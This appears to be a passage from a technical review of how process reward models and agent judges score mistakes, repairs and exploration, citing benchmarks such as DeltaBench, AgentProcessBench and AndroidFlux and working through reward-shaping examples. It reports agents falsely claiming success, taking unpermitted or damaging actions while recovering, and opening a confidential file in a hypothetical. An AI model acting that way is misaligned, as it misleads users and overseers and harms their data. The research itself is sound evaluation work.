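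Later work found that judges are more often too lenient than too strict. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from PRMBench, another benchmark for step-level judges. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM correctly identified 95% of right steps but only 31% of wrong ones. GenPRM-7B, which writes an analysis before it gives a score, was too strict and correctly identified 52% of right steps and 74% of wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues attribute leniency partly to training data, since 73.1% of the step labels in PRM800K are positive.

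They also argue that leniency does more harm than strictness when a judge chooses among answers. Suppose a share *p* of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts every right answer and a share *α* of the wrong ones. As the number of answers grows, the chance of choosing a right one approaches

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × α)

If 40% of the answers are right and the judge accepts 30% of the wrong ones, this limit is 69%, however many answers the developer samples. If the judge accepts no wrong answers, the limit is 100%, even if it also rejects many right ones. On this argument, a judge that rejects every self-correcting solution does little harm as long as the model sometimes solves the problem without a mistake, which may almost never happen on a hard problem. The proof also covers only the choice among finished answers, where how the model reached a right answer doesn't matter.

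A PRM can also fail to locate real errors and report false ones on the same set of problems. On the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, the PRM that Xie and colleagues trained on plain rollout labels located the first error in 12.6% of flawed solutions and reported an error in 40% of sound ones. Their full method located the first error in 35.8% of flawed solutions, but its false alarm rate was still about 40%.

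### Scores for unedited thinking

Zou and colleagues suspected that existing PRMs could judge the tidy final responses of reasoning models but not the thinking that precedes them, because the PRMs had been trained on text like the responses. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to score outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini Flash Thinking on 1,000 problems, splitting the thinking at blank lines and averaging the step scores. DeepSeek-R1's thinking scored higher on average, but the two models' scores overlapped heavily. The scores separated more clearly when the PRM judged only the final responses.

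Zou and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that the PRM does not reliably distinguish good thinking from bad. This inference holds only if one model's thinking was clearly better than the other's, and they give no independent measure of this.

In their second experiment, Zou and colleagues tested the scores by using them to choose training data. They ranked 59,000 Gemini outputs by the average step score from each of four PRMs, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each PRM's top 1,000. They compared the results with those from training on 1,000 random outputs and on 1,000 that people had curated. The table gives the fine-tuned model's accuracy in percent. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 science questions at PhD level.

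| Source of the 1,000 training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 71.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| The same 72B PRM, scoring only final responses | 36.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
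| Human curation | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |

The human-curated examples gave the best results overall, although the 72B PRM matched them on AIME 2024 and beat them there when it scored only the responses. The Math-Shepherd PRM's choices did worse than random ones on all four tests. Scoring the response instead of the thinking helped the 72B PRM only slightly, adding one AIME 2024 problem, four MATH500 problems and three science questions. This is weak evidence that the unedited thinking confused the PRM.

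The experiment provides even less evidence about backtracking, because Zou and colleagues did not count how often the chosen outputs backtracked or check whether the PRMs had given those passages lower scores. Selecting for a high average step score also favours easy problems, on which a model makes few mistakes. A thousand solutions to easy problems might be poor training data even if every step score were accurate, whereas human curators can choose for difficulty and variety.

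The pool contained better examples than the ones these PRMs selected. Zou and colleagues' own PRM, which they trained on thinking as well as responses, selected 1,000 outputs that brought the model to 84.8% on MATH500 and 47.5% on the science questions, both about six points higher than with human curation. This PRM also scores a solution's overall strategy, so better judgment of the thinking may not be the only reason for its success.

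### When turning back deserves a low score

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a benchmark of 1,236 outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models of the time, on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The researchers divided each output into sections, 16 on average. Annotators with graduate degrees marked whether each section was correct, whether it was useful and whether any reflection in it was effective. A judge has to find every section that contains an error, not only the first.

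No judge did this well. The best prompted judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 of 40.8 out of 100. The best process reward model (PRM), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had 29.2, and Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM had 2.2. Prompted judges got worse as the reasoning got longer. The PRMs' scores varied less with length but were lower overall.

The cut-off explains part of the PRMs' poor results. He et al. flagged a section only if its score was more than one standard deviation below the PRM's average. The lowest-scoring section of each output contained an error 49% of the time for the Qwen PRM and 32% of the time for Skywork's. Skywork's scores were therefore more informative than its F1 of 2.2 suggests.

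These results are about how well judges find errors and don't show whether judges give repairs the credit they deserve. A section can also contain both a mistake and its repair, and the annotators would mark it as containing an error.

On average, human annotators labeled about 67.8% of the reflections useless, meaning that they did not lead to the right answer, and 27% of the sections redundant. A judge that scores usefulness would be right to give many of these passages low scores. However, He and colleagues used automatic checks to select outputs that were likely to contain errors, so reflection probably succeeds more often in ordinary use.

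*ReasoningFlow* (2026) separates checks made during the reasoning from checks made after the model has reached an answer. The models it examined made about 19 checks per solution during the reasoning and 6 after reaching an answer. Earlier studies had found that most checks of a finished answer restate it, whether or not it is right. Checks during the reasoning were more useful. When one of them explicitly corrected an earlier statement, the correction was more likely than the original to be right and to contribute to the final answer.

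*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), which analyses 6,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B to 60 AIME problems, treats a little self-correction as healthy but repeated backtracking that clusters late in the solution as worrying. A judge may therefore be right to give lower scores to a fifth reversal in a row, but not to a single correction.

### Whether newer judges have the same problem

Nobody appears to have repeated Yang and colleagues' paired test on newer judges, so there is no direct evidence on whether the gap persists. It probably does for PRMs that receive only the steps so far and were trained on labeled data with few repaired mistakes. Developers still build PRMs for reasoning without self-correction, as in the main method of *The Weakest Link Tells It All*.

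Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent test in *GPRM*. Their PRM judges each step using all the later steps of the solution and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. Without the later steps, it located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, picked the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. With them, it picked the wrong step in 15.7%. They attribute most of this drop to detours, which a PRM without the later steps can mistake for errors.

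This explanation is plausible, but later steps can also help in more ordinary ways, such as by contradicting an earlier result. Hiding later steps lowered the PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench from 72.3 to 56.3, even though the short solutions in that benchmark leave little room for detours. In search, using later steps raised token use by 72%, because the developer has to complete every candidate before the PRM can score it.

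The training data is another reason to doubt that this PRM handles recovered mistakes well. PRM800K stops at the first error, so Zhang, Jiao and colleagues had a model continue the solution from each wrong step and kept only the continuations that ended in a wrong answer. No mistake in these examples is followed by a successful repair. The PRM could therefore have learned to mark a step wrong when the rest of the solution goes badly, in which case it might approve step 2 of trace A because the trace ends well.

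Newer benchmarks do not settle the question either. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses mistakes that leading models made naturally on very hard mathematics, and it labels a step wrong if the step contains a mistake or derives from one. Under this rule, step 3 of trace A is wrong, but step 4 can still be right. A judge's overall result on such a benchmark would still combine its scores for repairs with its scores for everything else.

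Strong prompted judges may have less trouble with repairs. Yang and colleagues' human checkers accepted nearly all of o1's labels, although o1 was given the correct answer. Other results for reasoning models from 2024 are mixed. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first error in a short solution, o1-mini had an average F1 of 87.9, compared with 75.8 for the larger version of Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' PRM two years later. On DeltaBench, which tests whether a judge can find every error in a long solution, o1-mini reached only 19.9, about half the score of GPT-4o mini, a general model without extended reasoning. Current reasoning models are much stronger and may not share this weakness.

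## How judges score exploration and recovery by agents

An agent's steps can change files, shopping baskets and other people's inboxes, so a judge scoring a repair has to know whether the agent noticed the problem and whether it undid the change.

The judge also has to allow for exploration that reasoning cannot replace. If the only way to find out which of two calendars holds a meeting is to open one, even a perfect reasoner would sometimes open the wrong one first.

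Suppose a user asks an agent to move the budget review to Friday and email the people invited. The agent takes six steps:

1. It opens the personal calendar, which doesn't contain the meeting.
2. It opens the team calendar and finds a budget review and a budget briefing.
3. It moves the budget briefing to Friday.
4. It notices the wrong title and moves the briefing back.
5. It moves the budget review to Friday.
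6. It emails the people invited to the review.

Step 1 is an exploratory step, step 3 is a mistake and step 4 is the repair.

### A separate label for exploration

AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues' collection of agent trajectories, has a label for steps like the first one. Its 1,000 trajectories come from five models, ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, that each attempted the same 200 tasks. The tasks come equally from four older benchmarks. HotpotQA contains questions that require several Wikipedia articles, GAIA contains research problems that need web searches and files, BFCL tests software tool use over many turns, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service under a company's policies. Annotators with computer science degrees labelled all 8,509 agent steps.

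A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, which includes identifying an earlier error and taking suitable action to correct it. A step gets 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. A step gets −1 if it is wrong or harmful, which includes misreading a tool's output, breaking a policy, and repeating a failed action without changing the approach.

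Later steps that depend on an error also get −1, as under the error propagation rule for mathematics, until the agent corrects it or moves on to an independent subtask. In the calendar example, the mistake at step 3 gets −1 and the repair at step 4 gets +1. Step 1 is harder to label. It made no visible progress, which suggests 0, but it ruled out one of two places to look, and the definition of +1 includes information that meaningfully reduces uncertainty.

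Two annotators labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. They could consult labels from three language models, which might have influenced them, but the final labels matched the models' labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. A separate group labelled 100 trajectories without this help and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps.

According to the labels, agents often succeed despite mistakes. In successful trajectories, the share of steps labelled −1 ranged from 3.8% on BFCL to 14.0% on HotpotQA. Some of these were recovered mistakes and others may not have affected the result, but Fan and colleagues do not separate the two.

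### Judges give too much approval

Fan and colleagues tested twenty language models as judges. They gave each model the whole trajectory and told it to judge every step only on the information available at that point. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with extended thinking, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, and the best open model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, matched it on 68.5%. The benchmark's statistics imply that about 63% of labels are +1, so a judge that gave every step +1 would have done better than eight of the twenty models.

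Fan and colleagues examined the errors of the best proprietary judge and the best open one. Both gave +1 too often, especially the open model. Both were also less accurate on neutral steps than on right or wrong ones, and they often labeled neutral steps as positive. This counts against the claim that judges generally punish exploration, because these two would more often wrongly reward an unproductive step than wrongly penalize it.

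The result may not apply to every judge. The prompt defined the neutral label and described exploration as reasonable, whereas a PRM that gives each step a single number has no such guidance. Only about one in twenty of the 8,509 steps was neutral, so the test of exploration was small. Some judges also marked some correct steps wrong because they invented constraints that were not in the task.

The labels are part of the difficulty. Fan and colleagues found that judges struggled to tell acceptable exploration (0) from wasteful repetition (−1) and from an exhaustive search that the task needs (+1). They explain that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent does or doesn't use what it found. This is plausible, but it conflicts with the instruction to avoid hindsight. A judge that ignores the search result should give step 1 the same label whether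 or not the personal calendar holds the meeting, while a judge that scores progress should label the two cases differently.

The prompt is also less explicit about repairs than the annotators' rules. Its definition of +1 doesn't include corrective action, and correction appears in the prompt only as a way to stop an error from spreading. Most repairs would still earn +1 as correct tool use that advances the task, but a judge could reasonably give some of them 0.

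Ranking agents by their share of right steps would favour one that gives up over one that keeps looking. The small Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents but a relatively high share of right steps. It tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it could make more mistakes.

### Judging each step independently

If judges scored every step independently, a mistake would no longer lower the scores of later steps. Fan and colleagues tested this on GAIA by having each judge choose among eight attempts at each task, once with mistakes lowering later scores and once with every step scored independently. The judge kept the attempts it judged successful, then used its step labels to pick one.

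| Judge | Accuracy with errors spreading | Accuracy with independent steps | Change in points | Change in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% | +3.7 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking | 64.2% | 50.9% | −13.2 | −7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | 52.8% | −5.7 | −3 |

The last column is an inference, because Fan and colleagues do not state the number of tasks. Every accuracy they report for this experiment is a rounded multiple of 1/53. So are most of the scores that *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) reports for the easiest of GAIA's three levels. The experiment therefore almost certainly used 53 tasks, and the changes are two, seven and three tasks.

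Changes of two or three tasks could easily be chance. The net loss of seven is harder to attribute to chance, but how much harder depends on how many results changed in each direction. Chance would produce a result this one-sided about once in 64 experiments if seven tasks got worse and none got better, but about once in 15 if nine got worse and two got better.

Spreading errors might help a capable judge because it rewards agents for repairing their mistakes, even though it seems harsher than scoring each step independently. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of a ten-step run. If it corrects the mistake at step 6, steps 4 and 5 are wrong and 80% of the steps are right. If it never corrects the mistake and all the later steps depend on it, seven steps are wrong and 30% are right. Independent scoring might find one wrong step in each run and rate both at 90%.

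Independent step labels may even have made the judges' choices worse. The two stronger judges chose correctly on 27 and 28 of the 53 tasks when they used these labels. When they ignored the steps and took the first attempt they rated successful, each chose correctly on 30.

### Ranking recovery actions by their consequences

Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, ranked recovery actions by their outcomes. The agents in their benchmark operate Android phones by tapping, swiping and typing. Lim and colleagues restored a phone to its state just after an agent's first mistake, had five models each propose the next action, and carried out each proposal from that same state. Twelve agents or versions of agents, including some that had proposed actions, then tried to finish the task from the result. Each action's score was the number that succeeded.

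At each restored state, Lim and colleagues paired the highest-scoring action with the lowest-scoring one and kept the pair if the scores differed by at least two. Of the 100 resulting pairs, 72 follow a mistake and 28 come from points where the run had no detected error. The method is a form of rollout labeling, but twelve agents of differing ability supply the continuations, so the result depends less on the strengths of any one model.

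They then tested reward models trained on UI-Genie, an existing dataset of better and worse phone actions. Its wrong actions come mainly from inserting errors into successful runs. For comparison, they ranked each pair by how likely a phone agent was to take each action. The table gives the share of pairs each method ranked correctly; random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | UI-Genie pairs | All 100 AndroidFlux pairs | 72 pairs after a mistake | 28 pairs without a mistake |
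|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, smaller training set | 0.904 | 0.490 | 0.444 | 0.607 |
| Reward model, larger training set | 0.915 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.607 |
| Likelihood under the phone agent MAI-UI-8B | 0.736 | 0.600 | 0.597 | 0.607 |

The reward models ranked more than 90% of the pairs from UI-Genie correctly, but after a real mistake they did no better than guessing. They were right on 32 and 35 of the 72 pairs, and guessing would usually get between 28 and 44 right. The models therefore couldn't reliably distinguish promising recovery actions from poor ones, but the results don't show that they systematically prefer the worse action. The results also don't show that the models score recovery below ordinary progress, because both actions in each of these pairs follow a mistake.

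Noise in the rankings probably explains part of this. Half the pairs have the minimum difference of two successes out of twelve. If every agent had a 50% chance of finishing after either action, luck alone would produce a difference of at least two in 54% of comparisons. Other success rates would produce such differences less often, but choosing the highest and lowest of several candidates makes them more common. Some labels are likely to be wrong, so even an excellent judge would score below 1.0.

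Lim and colleagues also report that at least one of five phone agents ranked the actions correctly in 82 of the 100 pairs, and suggest that combining the agents' preferences could cover most cases. But if five agents guessed independently at random, at least one would be right in about 97 of 100 pairs, so the result is no evidence that these agents have learned different things about recovery.

### Instructions that mention recovery

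Developers can also write recovery into a judge's instructions. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, did this for agents that use desktop, web and phone applications. Their judge turns the run into a written timeline, examines individual screenshots if the timeline lacks evidence, and puts each step into one of nine classes. Each class has a fixed score for reinforcement learning:

| Class | Meaning | Score |
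|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Completes part of the task | +0.15 |
| Correct decision | Chooses the right option where the text on the screen doesn't settle it | +0.10 |
| Error correction | Reverses an earlier wrong action | +0.05 |
| Neutral | Ordinary step on the right path | 0 |
| Off path | Detour, or a step in a wrong strategy | −0.05 |
| Missed correction | Continues past a clear sign of a problem | −0.05 |
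| Meaningless | Repeats an action with a known result that no later step needs | −0.05 |
| Wrong action | Causes a wrong final result, or a later step uses its wrong result | −0.15 |
| False claim | Reports an unfinished task as complete when no earlier wrong action caused the failure | −0.15 |

The scheme penalizes a mistake more once its effects have spread. In the calendar example, moving the wrong meeting would probably count as off path, because the agent put it back before using the result. The mistake lowers the score by 0.05 and the repair raises it by 0.05, so they cancel out. If the agent had emailed people about the wrong meeting before noticing, the mistake would have become a wrong action, and the same repair would have recovered only a third of the penalty.

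Exploration scores worse. The judge decides whether a step is off path by answering, "Would an ideal agent who knows the correct approach have taken this step?" An agent that already knew where the meeting was would never open the personal calendar, so on a strict reading step 1 loses 0.05, even though the agent being judged had no way of knowing where it was.

Wan and colleagues add twice the average step score to a score for the whole trajectory. If steps 5 and 6 are milestones and step 2 is neutral, the six steps average about 0.04, compared with 0.10 for an agent that took only steps 2, 5 and 6. The shorter run earns about 0.12 more reward. Most of the gap comes from averaging the same milestone scores over more steps, so even a detour with a net score of zero lowers the reward.

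Wan and colleagues classify steps more leniently when they test judges. Their benchmark, CUAStepBench, contains 278 trajectories with human labels on 5,634 steps, about 500 of them wrong. The annotators marked a step as wrong only if it damaged the outcome or the agent later relied on its faulty result. Detours and missed warnings therefore count as right when the agent recovers, although they would lose reward in training.

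On this benchmark, the 9-billion-parameter version of SeekJudge found 33.1% of the wrong steps, and 44.5% of the steps it flagged were wrong, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 4% of right steps. A version built from larger general models found 43.0% of the wrong steps. CUAJudge, an earlier judge running on GPT-5-mini with SeekJudge's instructions for labelling steps, found 30.6%. As on AgentProcessBench, missing errors was more common than flagging right steps. Wan and colleagues deliberately kept trajectories whose outcome was hard to determine, so judges may do better on ordinary ones. They don't report separate results for recovered detours.

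Wan and colleagues also used the scores in reinforcement learning. In one setting, where an agent edits presentations, adding the average step score to the reward raised success on unseen tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. Giving each step its own score as well did not consistently help, with changes ranging from −10.0 to +10.3 points across six settings. They did not measure whether either reward changed how often the agents corrected themselves.

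Lim and colleagues' instructions for finding an agent's first mistake protect exploration more directly. A "reversible-action grace policy" excuses a first attempt, a harmless missed tap or a wrong menu, as long as the agent commits nothing wrong and can try again. Another check drops a suspected mistake if later screenshots show the agent back on a useful path. Repeating a failed action without progress still counts as an error.

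On trajectories that people had labelled, 90.8% of the steps this procedure flagged were real errors, but it found only 50.8% of all errors. Lim and colleagues accepted the low figure because a missed error only made their dataset smaller. Missed errors would matter more in training, where the agent would receive no penalty for about half of its errors. The grace policy is unlikely to be the only cause of the misses, since the whole procedure favours precision.

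### Why a repaired action may still deserve a penalty

Lenient scoring works best when a repair leaves everything as it was. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied a common situation in which repairs often don't do this. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of applications for shopping, email, payments and similar tasks. Its agents write blocks of code that can make several changes. If a block fails halfway, the earlier changes have already taken effect. The agent receives an error message, rewrites the code and runs it again, which can repeat a change the user wanted only once.

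Trofimov and Novikov found 1,897 failed blocks that appeared to have made changes before failing, and in 70.6% of them the agent issued those changes again. Repeating a change isn't always harmful, so they replayed a sample of 200 cases and compared the databases before and after. They confirmed partial changes in 145 cases and could determine the outcome in 143. In 30 of these, the agent went on to do something the task did not allow. After weighting the sample to match the full set, they estimated a rate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

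Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries duplicated an effect. Four destroyed something unrelated to the task, such as the contents of a shopping basket that the user had filled before the run. The other six made a new mistake, such as ordering a product the user had not asked for. In all 30 cases, the harm remained at the end of the run.

A judge that reads only the code and messages might reward an agent for running corrected code after an error, because this looks like good recovery even when it causes harm. Trofimov and Novikov's automatic check for repeated calls found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harmful continuations, because an unwanted first order or deletion does not repeat an earlier call. A reliable judge would have to compare the state of the applications with what the task permitted.

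The rate may be different for current agents. One configuration of gpt-oss-20b produced 77 of the 143 cases, and only nine of the 200 sampled cases came from models released in 2026. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved shopping. Trofimov and Novikov also point out that some of the wrong orders could be ordinary planning errors unrelated to the failed code.

A repairable mistake can also be hard to fix in practice because the agent discovers it too late. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 failed runs by six agents on long desktop tasks. The error became visible a median of 17 steps after the action that caused it, and in 60% of the runs where it became visible, it did so at the final step. In one run, an agent ordering the user's usual lunch failed to open the order history at step 3, but the problem surfaced only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported success.

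Hu and colleagues measured recovery by restoring failed runs at points up to 25 steps after the mistake and letting the same agent continue without a warning. Even the best agent, starting from its most favourable point, completed only 25.5% of tasks within three attempts. No agent recognised more than 44.0% of its errors at any point. Agents succeeded only slightly more often when they noticed the error (15.6% of runs) than when they did not (12.2%). Many identified the problem but left the damaged data unchanged or repaired only part of it.

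A judge should therefore give most of the credit for restoring the environment and little for announcing that something is wrong. The low success rates also support penalising the original mistake even when the agent repairs it. If an agent recovers from one kind of mistake one time in four, a judge that scores only the successful run will greatly underestimate how harmful it would be to repeat that mistake. However, Hu and colleagues started only from failed runs, which left out the mistakes that agents had already repaired by themselves, so recovery is probably more common than their figures suggest.

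Successful repairs also vary in quality. For *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons between plans for dealing with harm that an agent had caused. People rated each plan on eight qualities, including speed, thoroughness, avoidance of new harm, communication and respect for the user's choices. They generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted repairs, even if these were less thorough or did less to prevent the problem from happening again. Communication and respect for the user's choices mattered more in some situations, such as mental health support.

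Li and colleagues trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to choose recovery plans in 50 computer tasks that begin after something has gone wrong. In human comparisons, the resulting repairs scored 120 Elo points higher than the unaided agent's, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. They scored 45 points higher than repairs chosen with a written list of the same qualities, which corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons.

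People's preferences for repairs can therefore guide an agent, but they vary widely between people. On the 130 pairs that two people rated, Cohen's kappa was only 0.15 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A single score for "error correction" hides these differences, and a reward model trained on average preferences will sometimes favour a repair that a particular user would reject.

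### Detours, costs and irreversible acts

These findings cover actions with very different consequences, so a judge that treats them all as recovered mistakes will score some of them wrongly. Grouping the actions by which effects remain after the repair is more useful.

| Kind of action | Example | What remains after the repair | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible detour | Opening the wrong calendar | One extra step | Neutral if the agent could not have known better |
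| Costly detour | Searching every calendar several times | Lost time, money or remaining steps | A penalty that reflects the cost |
| Irreversible or forbidden act | Emailing a private agenda to the wrong people | Harm to others, or a broken rule | A penalty that a later repair does not remove |

Strong penalties for reversible detours are hard to justify. Lim and colleagues compared agents that took over a run just before another agent's first mistake with agents that took over just after it. When the mistake came within the first three steps, it lowered the success rate by 8.8 percentage points on average. When the original agent had already taken at least seven steps, the drop was 3.4 points. The benchmark includes only recoverable errors and doesn't count harmless exploration as an error, so a typical detour should reduce success even less.

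Detours vary in how wasteful they are. Some repetition is necessary, for instance when a page loads slowly, but each extra step uses up part of a limited budget. Checking one's work uses some of that budget too. The OPPO AI Agent Team had an agent review its progress either after every step or only when a judge gave the step a low score. On GAIA's 165 validation tasks, the agent solved 92 without any review and 91 with a review after every step. It solved 93 when only the very lowest scores triggered a review, but 86 and 88 when the threshold was set higher. Most of these differences are too small to show how often an agent should review its progress, but they don't support rewarding every review.

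Irreversible and forbidden acts need a different standard, because an agent may commit them and still complete the task. Suppose an agent opens a confidential file without permission while looking for an address, closes it, and finds the address elsewhere. Under Fan and colleagues' rules, opening the file violates a policy and scores −1. Under the CUAStepBench rule, it could count as right because it affected neither the final result nor any later step. With rollout labels, the step would not be scored lower, since reading the file did not reduce the chance of finishing the task, and it might be scored higher if the file contained something useful.

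The need to explore doesn't excuse careless acts. An agent may have to press an unfamiliar button to find out what it does, but if the button might delete data, the agent should first read the documentation, make a copy or ask the user. If it skips these precautions and later repairs the damage, the repair still deserves credit for limiting the harm, because otherwise it would score no better than leaving the damage alone. The judge should also keep the original penalty, so that the careless act still lowers the agent's score.

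Judges often can't tell how to score an action from the action alone. In the calendar example, moving the wrong meeting is a reversible mistake if the calendar doesn't notify anyone. If it notifies everyone invited, some of them may have rearranged their Friday before the agent moves the meeting back. The agent's click is the same in both cases, so the judge has to know how the calendar is set up and whether the agent could have known that too.

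## What a step penalty does to the reward for repairing a mistake

Reinforcement learning turns step labels into rewards, and how it does so determines whether repairing a mistake increases the total reward. The simplest method adds 1 for each right step and subtracts 1 for each wrong one. The table shows the totals for the three traces of the remainder problem.

| Labelling rule | Trace A (repaired) | Trace B (wrong answer) | Trace C (no mistake) |
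|---|---|---|---|
| First-error rule, everything after the error is wrong | −3 | −1 | +3 |
| First-error rule, later steps get no score | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Error propagation and error cessation | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| Hard rollout labels, when the mistake passes | +5 | +1 | +3 |

If every step after the error counts as wrong, trace A scores lowest. The model found its mistake and reached the right answer, but it earns two points less than if it had stopped at the wrong answer. Error cessation ranks the traces sensibly. Hard rollout labels rank trace A above trace C, because they usually mark the step with the false total as correct and trace A has more steps that can earn points.

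### Why the penalty for the mistake is not the problem

Traces A and B are identical through step 3, so both have earned −1 by then under either of the rules that score all five steps by correctness. If the model stops there, it earns nothing more. If it writes steps 4 and 5, it earns −2 more when everything after an error counts as wrong, or +2 more under error cessation. Doubling or removing the penalty for step 2 would not change how stopping compares with continuing under either rule, because the model has already incurred that penalty in both cases.

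Penalising a mistake therefore need not discourage its repair. Scoring discourages repair when the repair step earns no more reward than stopping would. If the judge leaves the steps after a mistake unscored, stopping and repairing earn the same reward, and even a small length penalty would favour stopping.

The penalty does affect decisions that come before the mistake. Suppose a model can either try an approach that works 40% of the time or write a safe restatement of the problem. The attempt earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average and the restatement earns +1, so a judge that scores repairs perfectly could still discourage exploration.

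The argument also assumes that the training algorithm credits a step only with rewards from that step onwards. Some algorithms instead credit every step with the total for the whole trajectory, so the penalty for a mistake also lowers the credit for its repair. They subtract the average total of several attempts at the same problem to get the *advantage*, which sets how strongly training makes a step more or less likely. If the attempts are traces A, B and C, the average under error cessation is +1, so trace A gets an advantage of 0 and its repair step is not reinforced. If the attempts are only A and B, trace A gets an advantage of +1, and training reinforces all its steps, including the mistake.

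### How large an outcome reward has to be

Developers often add an outcome reward to the step scores. Let R be the reward for a right final answer. When everything after an error counts as wrong, trace A earns R − 3 and trace B earns −1, so repairing the mistake earns a higher total only if R is greater than 2. The threshold is 2 because trace A continues for two steps after trace B stops. In long reasoning the threshold is much larger. If the repair and the rest of the solution take twenty steps, R has to exceed 20.

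A repair may also fail. If the two extra steps lead to the right answer with probability *q*, repairing raises the expected reward when *q* × R is greater than 2. When *q* is 0.5, R has to exceed 4.

Developers can lower the required outcome reward by giving the step scores less weight. At a weight of 0.1, trace A needs an outcome reward above 0.2, and the twenty-step repair needs one above 2. Averaging the step scores also helps. Trace A then averages −0.6 and trace B −0.33, so any R above 0.27 is enough. Because averages lie between −1 and +1, an R above 2 is enough for every successful repair, whatever its length. But an outcome reward large enough to outweigh bad step scores also outweighs good ones.

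Under error cessation, trace A already earns more than trace B, and an outcome reward only widens the gap.

### Paying for changes in the chance of success

*Potential-based shaping* gives rewards at every step without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give each state a number called its potential, which can be an estimate of how promising the state is. The added reward for moving from one state to the next is

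added reward = γ × potential after the step − potential before the step

where γ is the discount, a factor that reduces the value of later rewards. Language-model training often sets γ to 1, and the added reward is then simply the change in potential.

Suppose a judge puts the model's chance of solving the remainder problem at 0.5 before the first step of trace A and revises that estimate after each step.

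| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of success | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Reward for the step | | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +0.1 |

The rewards add up to +0.5. Every estimate except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, which leaves 1.0 − 0.5. Trace C, with estimates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, also earns +0.5. Trace B ends on a wrong answer, so its last estimate is 0 and it earns −0.5.

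The same cancellation explains why the best behaviour stays the same. From any state, the shaped reward still to come equals the original reward still to come minus the potential of that state:

Q′(state, step) = Q(state, step) − potential(state)

Here Q is the total a model can expect if it takes a given step, and Q′ is the same total with shaping. Shaping subtracts the same amount for every step the model could take from that state, so it cannot change how those steps rank. After step 3 of trace A, repairing and finishing earns 1 − 0.1 = +0.9, while stopping earns 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. The difference is 1, the value of a right answer. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, notes that the formula holds for any policy, so near-optimal behaviour also stays near-optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, any other kind of added reward can make a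 worse policy look best.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives two conditions for this guarantee. Shaping has to use the same discount as the original reward, and the potential has to be zero once the trajectory has ended. The worked example meets the second condition because its last value, 1.0, is the outcome reward rather than a potential. At step 5 the potential falls from 0.9 to 0 and the right answer receives a reward of 1, which gives +0.1. The condition matters when the last value is only the judge's estimate. If the judge rated trace B's wrong answer at 0.8, the trace would receive +0.3 in total.

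*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that, if these conditions hold, the estimates can be wrong without changing which behaviour is best. Wrong estimates can still give credit to the wrong steps. Suppose a judge's estimate cannot recover after an error and stays at 0.1 after step 4. Trace A's total reward is still +0.5, but the repair gets 0 and the routine division at step 5 gets +0.9. The model then has to learn to repair from the outcome reward, as it would without a judge. If there is no outcome reward and the judge's last estimate is used instead, traces A and B both get −0.4, and the model has no incentive to repair anything.

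Shaping can therefore reward a repair at the step where it happens only if the estimate rises again afterwards. A judge trained to mark everything after an error as wrong does not give such an estimate, but Gan and colleagues' PRM, which estimates a separate repair probability, could. For computer-checked proofs, *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a potential that rises until the first error, collapses there and gives zero reward afterwards. This is reasonable for a formal proof, which fails if any step fails, but it would give no reward to step 4 of trace A.

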